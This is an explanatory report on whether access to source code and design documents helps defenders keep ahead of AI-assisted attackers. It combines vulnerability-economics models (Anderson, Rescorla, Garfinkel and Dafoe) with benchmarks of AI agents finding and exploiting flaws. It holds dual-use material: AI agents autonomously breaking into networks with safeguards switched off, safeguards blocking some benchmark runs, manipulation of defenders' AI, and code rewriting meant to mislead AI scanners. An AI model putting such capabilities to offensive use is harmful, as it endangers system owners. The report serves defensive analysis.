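# Does access to source code and design documents let defenders offset AI-assisted attackers?

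## What attackers and defenders can each see

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's owner forbids, such as read another customer's records or run commands on a company's server. Attackers search for vulnerabilities to use them and defenders to remove them, often working from different information. A bank's security team can read the source code of the bank's website (the text its programmers wrote) and the documents that explain how the site should behave. A stranger on the internet can only send the site requests and see what comes back.

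Testers call the security team's position white-box access and the stranger's position black-box access. Grey-box access is in between. The tester has a user account or some of the documentation, but no source code.

People debated whether white-box access gives defenders a lasting advantage before modern AI. Twenty-odd years ago the debate was mostly about open-source software, and the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson modeled the question mathematically. In practice the answer mattered less than it might have, because checking a large codebase for flaws took skilled people weeks or months, and hardly anyone had the resources to read all the code they owned. Many defenders relied on fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an account of how the maker of the Firefox browser looks for flaws,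 reports that fuzzers reach some parts of the code poorly. Elite researchers find what fuzzers miss, largely by reasoning through the source, but they are slow and there are few of them.

Mozilla, which had been trying Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, said in April 2026 that computers had gone within months from being unable to do this kind of reasoning to excelling at it. According to TechSpot, Mozilla contrasted months of costly human effort to find a single bug with a model that scans large parts of the codebase and gives engineers a long list. An AI agent (a language model that can run programs, look at the results and decide what to try next) can now get through a large codebase in hours. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a claim by Palo Alto Networks that the newest models did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks on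 a system to find its weaknesses) in under three weeks. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it has an interest in the claim.

The owner of a codebase can now make use of their access to the code. But attackers also have AI agents, and it is much less clear how much not having the code hinders those agents.

### The life of a vulnerability

On 6 May 2026, the maintainers of curl, an open-source program that moves data over the internet and is built into many other products, received the results of an AI review by Mythos. The review covered about 178,000 lines of code, according to the blog of curl's lead developer, daniel.haxx.se. Epoch AI reports that it found one low-severity vulnerability and produced four false positives, which are reports of flaws that don't exist.

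Until it is discovered, such a flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. Zero-days can survive for years in well-tested code. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that finding vulnerabilities involves undecidable problems. No algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether some input will drive it into a forbidden state, so we should not expect a complete search. In practice, searchers usually stop when they run out of money or patience, so the cost of searching matters a great deal here.

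Whoever suspects a flaw then has to show that it is real, usually with a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw, often only by crashing the program. An exploit, which is an input or program that uses the flaw to cause an actual breach, can take much more work. Modern systems randomize the layout of a program's memory and block unexpected jumps in its execution, and CSET points out that these protections act while the program runs and don't appear in the vulnerable code itself. Reading the source therefore helps more with finding a flaw than with exploiting it. An attacker needs to do both, while a defender can often start on the repair once they have a proof of concept, although a working exploit is useful for checking that the repair holds.

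Defenders repair a flaw with a patch, a change to the code meant to remove it. A bad patch blocks one route to the flaw but leaves its root cause in place, so a slightly different attack still works. Fixing the root cause requires understanding the surrounding program, which makes white-box access nearly essential.

The developer then publishes the patch, and every user has to install it. Until they do, the flaw is an N-day, a disclosed vulnerability that remains open wherever the fix is missing. This stage can be the most dangerous, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Google has reported that an AI framework turned security patches into exploits with no human involved (Riley 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Large organisations meanwhile tend to test an update before they roll it out, in case it breaks something. The security technologist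 Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, treats the speed of patching and installation as one of the main unknowns in the contest between attack and defence. A vendor's access to its own source code can shorten the time to a patch, but it doesn't protect customers who haven't installed that patch.

### Four cases

The defender's initial advantage depends on how the software is distributed. Most commercial software ships as a binary, the compiled, machine-readable form of the program. Vendors often strip the binary, removing function names and other aids to reading. An attacker with a copy of the binary can still try decompilation, which reconstructs readable, approximate source code.

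| Case | What the defender sees | What the attacker sees | Defender's information lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service with private code, such as an online bank | Source code, design documents, server logs | Responses to requests, perhaps through a user account | Large |
| Commercial software shipped as a binary, such as a desktop office program | Source code and design documents, if the defender is the vendor | The binary | Smaller |
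| Open-source software, such as curl | Source code and public documentation | The same | None |
| Product assembled from other firms' components, such as a security camera | Its own code; for bought-in parts, often only a binary | The shipped product, plus the source of any open-source parts | Patchy |

Attackers of a private hosted service lack its code, and they also have to run every experiment on the defender's servers, where somebody may notice. An attacker who has a copy of the software can experiment privately for as long as the budget lasts. Schneier considers software that an organisation has an AI write for its own use to be about as protected as a private hosted service, since outsiders generally have no code to analyse. The software loses that protection if someone uploads it to a shared library.

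When a program ships as a binary, the vendor can use the source code to defend it, but the hospital or factory that runs it usually has only the binary, as the attacker does, and has to wait for the vendor's patches. Schneier wrote in April 2026 that he believed AI tools would soon find vulnerabilities just by analysing a copy of a shipped product. If he is right, keeping the source private will protect a vendor's product only slightly better than publishing it.

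Attackers and defenders can both read open-source code, so it gives neither side a head start. Schneier expects attackers to target it most, because flaws are easier to find in source code. Finding them no longer takes an expert. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) recounts how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. More than 40,000 websites use the plugin. He reported the flaw, but someone else who found it the same way might have exploited it.

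In assembled products, whether the defender or the attacker knows more varies from part to part. A camera maker may know its own code well but know less about an open-source library inside the camera than an attacker who has spent a week studying that library.

### Three claims

Arguments about source access tend to conflate three claims: that it helps people and AI agents find flaws, that it helps defenders more than attackers, and that this difference will persist as AI improves. A summary of an analysis by Aikido, a company that sells AI penetration testing, makes all three in a few lines. It reports that, across 1,000 real tests, white-box tests found seven times as many critical issues as grey-box tests, and concludes that defenders have a structural advantage that the newest models cannot easily replicate from outside. The sevenfold figure, if it holds up, supports only the claim about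 finding flaws.

**Source access helps find flaws.** The best evidence would come from giving the same agent the same system and budget, once with the code and once without, and counting the confirmed vulnerabilities. Comparisons across customers are weaker, since firms that share their code may differ from those that don't. Code plausibly helps by showing whether odd behavior is a real flaw, which an outsider has to work out by trial and error. A penetration tester writing for SANS, which sells security training, describes fifteen years of "source-assisted" testing, in which his team attacks the running system and checks the code whenever something behaves oddly.

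The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that results from tests in which models analyse source code "do not reliably transfer" to settings where attackers cannot get at the code. A high score on such a test is good evidence about defenders and about attacks on open-source software, but poor evidence about an attack on a service whose code is private.

Access to source code doesn't favor defenders of open-source software, because attackers have the code too. Elsewhere, the advantage depends on whether defenders find the flaws that attackers would have found, and fix them first. Counting the flaws defenders find won't settle that, because AI models can find different flaws in the same code. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Echo ran three AI models over the same three open-source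 projects, with the same framework and validation process. After Echo removed duplicates and false positives, 446 findings came down to 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and each of the other 100 was found by only one.

If searches overlap that little, a defender who fixes everything one model finds may leave most of what an attacker's model would find. But Echo is an interested party, the issues were only potential, and a defender can run several models several times. Still, the study is a reason to ask for evidence about overlap, and about how many flaws attackers later exploit in software its owners have already searched with AI.

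Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. That constraint could outweigh the advantage defenders get from knowing more about their own systems.

**The difference lasts as AI improves.** To test this, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with and without source code on successive model generations, and track how well agents do on stripped binaries. Even a steady ratio would not be fully reassuring. Suppose, for illustration, that finding a certain flaw costs $1,000 with the source and $10,000 without it. If AI makes both searches a hundred times cheaper, the defender keeps a tenfold cost advantage, but the attacker now pays only $100, and many targets are worth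 that much to an attacker.

Regardless of the ratio, the defender's lead could also last if defenders use it early and leave few flaws for attackers to find. This may have happened with curl, whose maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners over the code before Mythos, which found only one more flaw, of low severity. But curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and most software has been audited far less.

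### What AI agents can do in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second test from 20 that became known more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two zero-days. V8 is open source, so these results apply to the case where attackers and defenders can see the same code.

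OpenAI also reports that, in assessments its experts led, Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two companies probably defined "hardened" differently. Both have commercial interests in the field.

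The most telling result for an attacker without inside knowledge comes from a simulated company network in which the AI Security Institute, a British government body, had deliberately left no route for a model to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of about $168 each, and that the models formed hypotheses about the network and built their own tools to test them. The models had no login credentials, but a setup mistake gave them more access to internal systems than the institute intended, no security team was there to respond, and the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

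Those safeguards create another difference between the two sides, besides access to the code. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial security work can apply for Mythos. When defenders do well with Mythos, some of their success may be due to the model rather than the source code they gave it.

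For now, attackers seem to be getting results with much less than source code and design documents. On 24 November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it attributed largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap models. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses those attackers used was new. The agency thought the victims had failed to do the basics, so better access to source code would have helped few of them.

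## What theory predicts about source access

Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that publishing a program's source code helps attackers and defenders equally. Some readers took him to mean that open-source software is never safer than closed software. He replied in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005) that his theorem holds only under ideal conditions and is useful for showing which departures from them matter.

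### Anderson's theorem

The model comes from software reliability. Engineers had long noticed that a large system needs about 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures. Suppose a random hour of testing hits a certain flaw with probability ε. The chance that the flaw survives t hours is then about e^(−εt). Testers will almost certainly have removed any flaw with ε well above 1/t, and flaws with ε well below 1/t hardly ever show up, so most of the remaining failures come from flaws with ε of about 1/t. If the program started out with a wide spread of flaws, from easy to very hard to find, some always have ε near 1/t, and the failure rate after t hours of testing is about K/t. K is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code and is lower for better code.

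Suppose that working without the source makes each flaw λ times harder to find. If earlier testers spent t hours with the source, a newcomer without it finds flaws at a rate of K/(λt). But if the earlier testers also lacked the source, their t hours were equivalent to only t/λ hours with it. The newcomer's rate is then K/(λ × t/λ), which is K/t again because λ cancels.

With K = 10, λ = 4 and 1,000 hours of earlier testing, the waiting times are as follows.

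| Earlier testing | Next searcher | Average wait for the next flaw |
|---|---|---|
| With source | With source | 100 hours |
| With source | Without source | 400 hours |
| Without source | Without source | 100 hours |
| Without source | With source | 25 hours |

Under Anderson's theorem, the first and third rows are equal. An online bank that tests its own private code is in the second row, where λ doesn't cancel and the attacker waits four times as long. The last row is the worst for defenders. A camera maker could end up there if it tests an open-source component only from the outside while attackers read the code.

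Anderson considered software that insiders test with access to the source code before outsiders test it without that access. He thought the insiders' contribution would soon stop mattering. Dozens of employees might work on the code for months, but tens of thousands of outside testers would follow, and their effort would outweigh the insiders' even at λ = 100. That was reasonable when reading source code required salaried experts, but an owner who can run thousands of AI agents on the code may be able to keep up with the outside testers.

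Anderson cites Fenton and Neil's estimate that λ is 3 to 5 for mature systems. They were writing in 1999 about software defects in general, so tests of AI agents with and without source code are a better guide today. But whatever its value, λ only multiplies the attacker's work, and an attacker can buy more work. In the second row, an attacker who runs 40 agents in parallel waits about 10 hours instead of 400. To restore the 400-hour wait, the defender would need to have done 40,000 hours of testing instead of 1,000.

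The attacker still pays for 400 agent-hours, while someone with the source code would pay for 100. Whether that matters depends on the price of an agent-hour and the value of the target. The calculation assumes that the 40 agents don't repeat one another's work and that the attacker can test the target undisturbed, which wouldn't be possible with a live bank.

### A million obscure flaws

In Anderson's other example, which is much bleaker for defenders, a system has a million flaws, each so obscure that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find it. Because there are so many, an attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours, a thousand times as much, removes about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that the attacker's flaw was among them is about 0.1%.

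The table below applies the same arithmetic to a larger λ or fewer flaws. The first row is Anderson's case, and in the other rows only the defender has the source.

| Number of flaws | Hours to hit a given flaw, with source | λ | Hours for an attacker to find one | Chance that a million hours of defence had already removed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 4 | 4,000 | 0.1% |
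| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 4 | 4 million | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 4 | 4,000 | 63% |

A larger λ increases the attacker's work but doesn't improve the defender's coverage, and the same is true of having fewer flaws that are all equally obscure. The defender's coverage improves when each flaw is easier to find. In the second and last rows, the attacker initially faces the same 4,000 hours of work, but five million hours of defence would leave about 995,000 flaws in the second row and about seven in the last.

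AI presumably makes flaws easier to find for everyone. If it makes each of the million flaws a thousand times easier to find, a defender's million hours would remove 63% of them, up from 0.1%. But an attacker without the source, at λ = 4, would find a first flaw in four hours. So a lot depends on whether the defender puts in those million hours before attackers get the same tools.

### Where the symmetry breaks

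The theorem assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to work, that they are independent, that testers find them at random and that somebody fixes each one immediately. Anderson doubted that real software meets these conditions, based on a rough comparison of Windows and Linux. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so it had presumably had more testing and should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable, but it clearly wasn't. He concluded that differences in code quality, or in how well users test and report, had offset the extra testing. If so, those differences can be bigger than a λ of 3 to 5.

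Delay in fixing bugs is the most obvious departure. Anderson cites an account that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Source access also affects attackers' delays. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can browse the Linux source to see whether it applies there, while an attacker interested in Windows has to build test cases. Keeping code private can therefore delay attackers, but this helps only if the vendor uses the extra time to fix the flaw.

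Several recent models drop the assumption of instant fixing. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats open vulnerabilities as a queue, which a flaw leaves when someone patches or exploits it. The paper finds that if AI speeds up the arrival, patching and exploitation of flaws by the same factor, the rate of successful exploits can still rise. The simplest reason is that more flaws arrive each month. If attackers still exploit one flaw in ten before it is patched, ten times as many flaws lead to ten times as many successful exploits. Break-ins can therefore increase even when both sides gain equally, in Anderson's sense.

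Faster discovery can even do harm. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company whose supply of hidden flaws refills as it deploys new software. In the model, if usable findings arrive faster than staff can deal with them, the backlog leaves the company more exposed. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), where active attackers draw in others, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. Anderson had noted a milder problem, that giving outside testers the source would give the vendor many more bugs to fix early on. He thought this could be a good reason to keep the source closed.

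Testing has had less time to remove flaws from new code, so Anderson expected new code to dominate a program's overall reliability. If a vendor adds flaws as fast as it removes them, testing doesn't reduce their number. Experienced testers therefore look at new code first. Anderson thought one real advantage of source access for an attacker was that it makes new code easier to identify. A vendor that keeps its code private denies attackers this advantage and can still use it in its own testing.

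Flaws are also often related. When Anderson was writing, most reported vulnerabilities in operating systems were stack overflows, in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for. At first this helped attackers, who could build one test tool and try it on many systems. Later it helped defenders, who built protections against the whole class. In his other example, the processors that protect cash-machine PINs had received little attention outside the payment industry for some twenty years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed and made the technology largely ineffective. Secrecy had probably delayed the discovery of these flaws but had not removed them.

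The bugs that testers find also depend on where they look. One person can test a program until it seems very reliable, and a second person will quickly find more bugs. Hostile testers tend to do better than paid ones. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany lost legal access to it and worked hard to break the encryption. Volunteers are unlikely to give Linux's smartcard drivers the attention that an enemy government might. Anderson wasn't persuaded that this favours attackers in general, because if flaws are scattered at random, no part of the code is a better place to look than any other. But he also observed that security failures often happen in the boring parts of a product. AI should help the code's owner here, because assigning an agent to a device driver doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to do dull work.

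### Do flaws run out?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla tried to determine whether real software resembles the last row of the table or the first. He used records from a public US database of vulnerabilities to check whether people found fewer flaws in a program as it aged. He found no reliable slowdown for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. Two of these were open source and two closed, so the result is consistent with Anderson's theorem, though four programs are a very small sample.

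Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year they entered the code. Only one of the four groups, 1999, showed a clear decline. Finally, he pooled all 1,391 usable records, which he thought would exaggerate any decline. Even then, the supply of flaws seemed to halve only every 2.5 years. Another passage in the paper gives 3.5 years, and his fitted curve implies about 2.8. He could not rule out the possibility of no decline at all.

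He drew an uncomfortable conclusion. Because publishing a flaw turns it into an N-day, doing so is worthwhile only if

p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

where p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have rediscovered the flaw, C_private is the damage attackers do while only they know about it, and C_public is the damage after it becomes public. If the private damage is a tenth of the public damage, p has to be above 91%. And if flaws are practically unlimited, p is close to zero.

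Rescorla had no measure of how hard people were searching, so growing effort could have hidden a shrinking supply of vulnerabilities. That June, a reader, Birger Toedtmann, objected in a mailing-list exchange with Rescorla that the economic reasoning left out the damage from automated, large-scale attacks. The objection is stronger now because AI tools let a small group attack many targets at once, which raises the private damage. The tools probably also raise p, because many more people can search the same code.

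The argument also has an exception that favours private code. Rescorla noted that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it, which is generally impossible with open-source software. He worried that attackers would work backwards from a closed-source vendor's patches, but with a hosted service they don't get the patches. The bank changes the code on its own servers, and nobody outside need know that there was a flaw. For such a defender, finding and fixing flaws is worthwhile at a much lower p.

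Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a related result about attacks on AI systems. If the set of possible attacks is finite, testing always has some chance of finding each one, and repairs work and last, then the defender eventually fixes everything. If the set keeps growing, the defender may never finish, even if they eventually fix any given weakness. Applied to Anderson's million obscure flaws, their bound on testing time gives about 17 billion hours for a 95% chance of having removed them all.

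### When both sides search harder

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens as attackers and defenders both invest more. In their model, a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them while the defender independently finds D. On average, the defender also finds a fraction D/N of the attacker's flaws, which leaves the attacker with A × (1 − D/N) zero-days.

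Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them with equal effort. If each finds 10, the attacker ends up with 9 zero-days. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. The number falls back to 9 when each finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker until the defender has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this compatible with Rescorla's pessimism, which would describe the early stage of the search.

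Their model doesn't include source access, but λ is simple to add. If an attacker without the source finds a quarter as many flaws for the same effort, the peak drops from 25 zero-days to about 6. The peak still comes when the defender has found half the flaws, and the attacker can raise it back to 25 with four times the effort. Source access therefore reduces the danger during this period, but the period ends when the defender has found most of the flaws. Source access also helps the defender get there sooner, because each hour of searching finds more flaws.

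The model assumes that no new flaws appear and that the last flaw is as easy to find as the first. If both sides search at random, as in Anderson's model, the number of zero-days still peaks at 25 but then falls slowly and never quite reaches zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defenders would clearly win if tools ever let them find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

They also pointed out that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour defence. If attacker and defender each find the same 10 flaws, the attacker has no zero-days. Before modern AI there was very little overlap. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports figures from a bug-bounty company's model, in which attackers' and defenders' finds overlapped by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature software. Although the company's business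 is bounties, its model predicted that paying for better search tools would drain attackers' stockpiles faster. In Echo's comparison of three AI models, most potential issues turned up in only one model's results, which suggests that AI has not yet produced much overlap either.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats everyone who wants the flaws fixed as a single defender, which hides large differences among defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies this analysis to organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. Such an organisation could still be in the dangerous part of the curve long after the best-funded companies have left it.

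### The current forecasts

Anthropic expects roughly the curve that Garfinkel and Dafoe drew. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) forecast that defence will dominate in the long run, after a "fraught" transition in which attackers might have the advantage. They cite fuzzing, which people once feared would help attackers but which is now a standard defensive tool. They also expect defenders to use AI to fix bugs before new code ships. That would make one of the weakest assumptions in these models, that no new flaws appear, more realistic.

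Anthropic sells the AI in question. The comparison with fuzzing is also limited, because fuzzers don't write exploits. In Anthropic's test on known Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while an earlier model produced two. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched at the time, so they were far from "fixed at once". Carlini and colleagues also argue that there are a limited number of classes of vulnerability. That may be true, but defenders have to find the individual flaws, and one class can contain a great many.

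Schneier is less willing to predict which side will win. Four of his five unknowns correspond to something in the models. How well AI finds flaws in closed-source products corresponds to λ, which he expects to shrink. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, also expect the advantage from inside knowledge of a network to shrink, though they consider it substantial for now. How secure AI-written code will become corresponds to K, and Schneier thinks reliably flawless code would give defenders an enormous advantage. How quickly vendors and customers can patch bears on the assumption that flaws are "fixed at once". How plentiful and how subtle the remaining flaws are determines which row of the table applies. None of the models includes his last unknown, whether attackers can manipulate the defenders' own AI systems.

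Schneier also points out that attackers can spread the cost of finding a flaw over every target that runs the same software, which Anderson's formula leaves out. Paying four times as much to find a flaw is a minor expense if it gives access to a thousand companies, but if the software runs in only one place, the attacker has to recover the whole cost from a single victim. λ should therefore protect custom software much better than a mass-market product. Defenders can also share costs by pooling what they find, but Schneier is unsure whether they will.

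van der Baan (2026), in *The Symmetry Problem*, questions whether either side's AI is looking in the right places. He writes for NCC Group, which sells security testing and so has an interest in the value of human testers. His argument is that attackers' and defenders' tools learned from the same public record of vulnerabilities, and therefore miss the same things. They are good at well-documented flaws and poor at flaws in business logic, where the program does what its code says but not what its owner intended. For example, a website may let a logged-in customer open another customer's records because nobody wrote the check that should prevent it. The request looks perfectly normal, so a scanner passes it as clean.

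He cites success rates of about 87% on known vulnerabilities and 13% under realistic, unfamiliar conditions. The figures come second-hand from another site's benchmark analysis, and several of his other examples date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may well do better. His argument doesn't necessarily conflict with Echo's result, because two models can look for the same kinds of flaw and still find different examples.

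If he is right, the overlap that Garfinkel and Dafoe hoped for would help defenders only with the kinds of flaw that the tools can detect. A human attacker who understands the business could look for the rest with little competition. Finding those flaws first may take more than source code. In the customer-records example, the code contains no sign of the missing check, so an AI agent would need something else, such as a design document, to learn that customers are supposed to see only their own records.

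## AI agents tested with and without source code

*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 13 open-source Android apps, with and without the source code. In both cases the agent had the app's APK, the compiled file that a phone installs, which the researchers had obfuscated to make it harder to read.

### Thirteen Android apps

The agents attacked the apps from two positions. A malicious-app attacker already has their own app on the victim's phone. A remote attacker has only an ordinary account on the app's server. One of the 13 apps has no server, so the agents attacked only 12 remotely.

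To judge the attacks, the researchers wrote 495 probes, automatic checks that a security property still holds. For example, the home-automation app Home Assistant can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so one probe checks whether an attacker has changed the phone's recorded location. Probes don't depend on a list of known flaws, so an agent can get credit for finding a new one. The researchers found 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities while building and running the benchmark.

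Each of five agents had two attempts of up to two hours at every combination of app, position and source access. A combination counted as a success if either attempt triggered a probe. The agents succeeded in 36 of 125 combinations (28.8%) without the source and 41 of 125 (32.8%) with it.

| Model | Malicious app, without source | Malicious app, with source | Remote attacker, without source | Remote attacker, with source |
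|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All five | 26 of 65 | 27 of 65 | 10 of 60 | 14 of 60 |

Most of the gain was in remote attacks, and half of that remote gain came from a single flaw in the file-sharing program ownCloud that had been public since 2023. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 each gained one success by exploiting it. GPT-5.6 Sol read the public advisory during its run, and Opus 5 mentioned the flaw's official identifier. Only the agents with source code had unrestricted internet access, which may explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues don't present the gap as a controlled measurement of the effect of source access.

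With only 13 apps, the rates are also very uncertain. When the researchers resampled the apps, the 95% interval around the 28.8% rate ran from 14.4% to 46.2%. The gap between the rates with and without source code is less uncertain than that interval suggests, because both rates come from the same apps, but chance could easily produce a difference of five successes. Of the 77 successes, 30 came where the other of the two attempts failed. Two apps, OwnTracks and Termux, were successfully attacked more often without the source code.

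On the other hand, source access may help more than the test showed. Anthropic's safeguards blocked Opus 4.8 in 25% of its runs and Opus 5 in 42%, even though Anthropic had verified the researchers' account for security work. Each of these models had the same number of successes with and without source code, while the other three models' combined total rose from 21 out of 75 to 26. The apps are also open source, so the models may have seen the code in training and remembered some of it when they had only the APK.

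The success rate is also a coarse measure. All 20 combinations involving the article-saving app wallabag succeeded, and none involving Conversations, Jerboa or Moe Memos did, so the success rate couldn't reflect any effect of source access for four of the 13 apps. Counting distinct flaws gives a bigger difference. The agents found 12 without the source and 17 with it. They found seven of the flaws only with the source and two only without it.

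An agent without the source code still had the compiled app and standard tools for decompiling it, so the test compares source code with a fairly good substitute. An attacker facing a bank's private server has no compiled copy to decompile.

Vendors can affect how good the substitute is. JavaScript programs often ship as readable source. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that rewrites such programs to mislead AI agents without changing what the programs do. The researchers tested four agents on 40 real applications, using only vulnerabilities that became public after the models' release. The rewriting cut the number of flaws each agent found by 52% to 61%. Claude Code, for instance, found every flaw in the original programs but only 45% in the rewritten ones. A conventional obfuscator was less effective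 against all four agents.

A vendor that keeps the original code private might therefore have an advantage even over attackers who have a copy of the program. But Tian and colleagues used off-the-shelf agents, and attackers may well adapt theirs. The method also doesn't help open-source projects, since anyone can download the original code.

### Web applications

XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests of live websites, tested Claude Mythos Preview on old versions of open-source web applications that had known flaws. A model passed a case only if it demonstrated a working exploit within 80 actions, such as running a script. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6. When both models also had the source code, Mythos missed 55% fewer than Opus 4.6.

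Both percentages compare one model with another, so neither measures how much the source code helped. Together, they imply that it helped Mythos more. Suppose Opus missed 100 flaws without the source and 80 with it. Mythos would then have missed 58 without it and 36 with it, so the source would have cut Opus's misses by 20% and Mythos's by 38%. Mythos would have the larger percentage cut whatever numbers we chose for Opus.

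This is some evidence against Schneier's expectation that attackers will manage better and better without source code. But it comes from only one pair of models on one company's benchmark, and the Android test doesn't show the same pattern. In that test, GLM-5.2, the weakest of the five models, gained as much from the source code as any other.

XBOW also tested models with the source code but without the live site. Removing the live site hurt performance more than removing the source did, even though every flaw in the set was visible in the code. Mythos's performance fell less than other models' without the live site, which fits Ziegler's view that its greatest strength is reading code.

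The scoring probably explains part of the result, because it is hard to demonstrate a working attack on a site you can't access. The result also suits a company whose business is testing live sites, as Ziegler more or less acknowledges. It still matters for private hosted services, because attackers already have access to the live site, which was more useful than source code on this benchmark. Defenders have both, and the models did best with both.

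Escape's *Modern AI-powered Pentesting Tools In-Depth benchmark* comes closer to a direct test. Escape ran Cascade, the AI penetration-testing product it sells, on four web applications with and without their source code. Two were real open-source programs, the feedback portal Fider and the photo gallery Photoview. Cascade found 26 flaws in Fider without the source code and 28 with it. In Photoview, it found 12 without the source code and 28 with it.

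The other two applications were deliberately vulnerable. Cascade's count went from 19 to 20 on Duck Store, which Escape wrote itself, and from 36 to 49 on Juice Shop, a training application whose flaws are so well documented that Escape leaves it out of its conclusions. Escape also ran Claude Opus 4.8 without Cascade. Source access barely changed Opus's counts on the three applications where Escape tested it both ways: 23 and 24 on Juice Shop, 18 and 17 on Duck Store, and 7 both times on Fider.

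The extra flaws that Cascade found with the source were mostly minor. High-severity findings rose from 14 to 15 on Duck Store and stayed at 4 on Fider and 7 on Photoview. Escape overstates this result when it concludes that testing from outside missed no severe flaw that source access would have caught, because Duck Store's count rose and equal counts can contain different flaws. Escape also checked its own findings and is trying to persuade customers who can't share their code.

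Black-box results are easy to misread without a matching run that includes source code. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models with and without source code in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* Given the code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised 92% of the vulnerable functions. Without source code, general-purpose models found only 4% to 8% of the flaws in five web applications, or 10% to 19% with extra security tools.

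The white-box and black-box tests used different programs and tasks, so the tenfold difference in results can't be attributed to source code alone. In the white-box test, the model only had to judge one function at a time, and it wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless ones. In the black-box test, it had to explore a whole application. Dahiya and colleagues also build their own security models, which they report did better than the general-purpose ones.

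OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes a black-box test, according to *Will Cybercriminals Use Mythos-Class Models Against Black-Box Web Applications?*, a post by the security vendor Transmit Security. The agent had to find fairly simple flaws in web applications from outside, without their source code. Such a test can show what an outsider might achieve, but measuring the effect of source access would require a second run on the same applications with the code.

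### Aikido's figures

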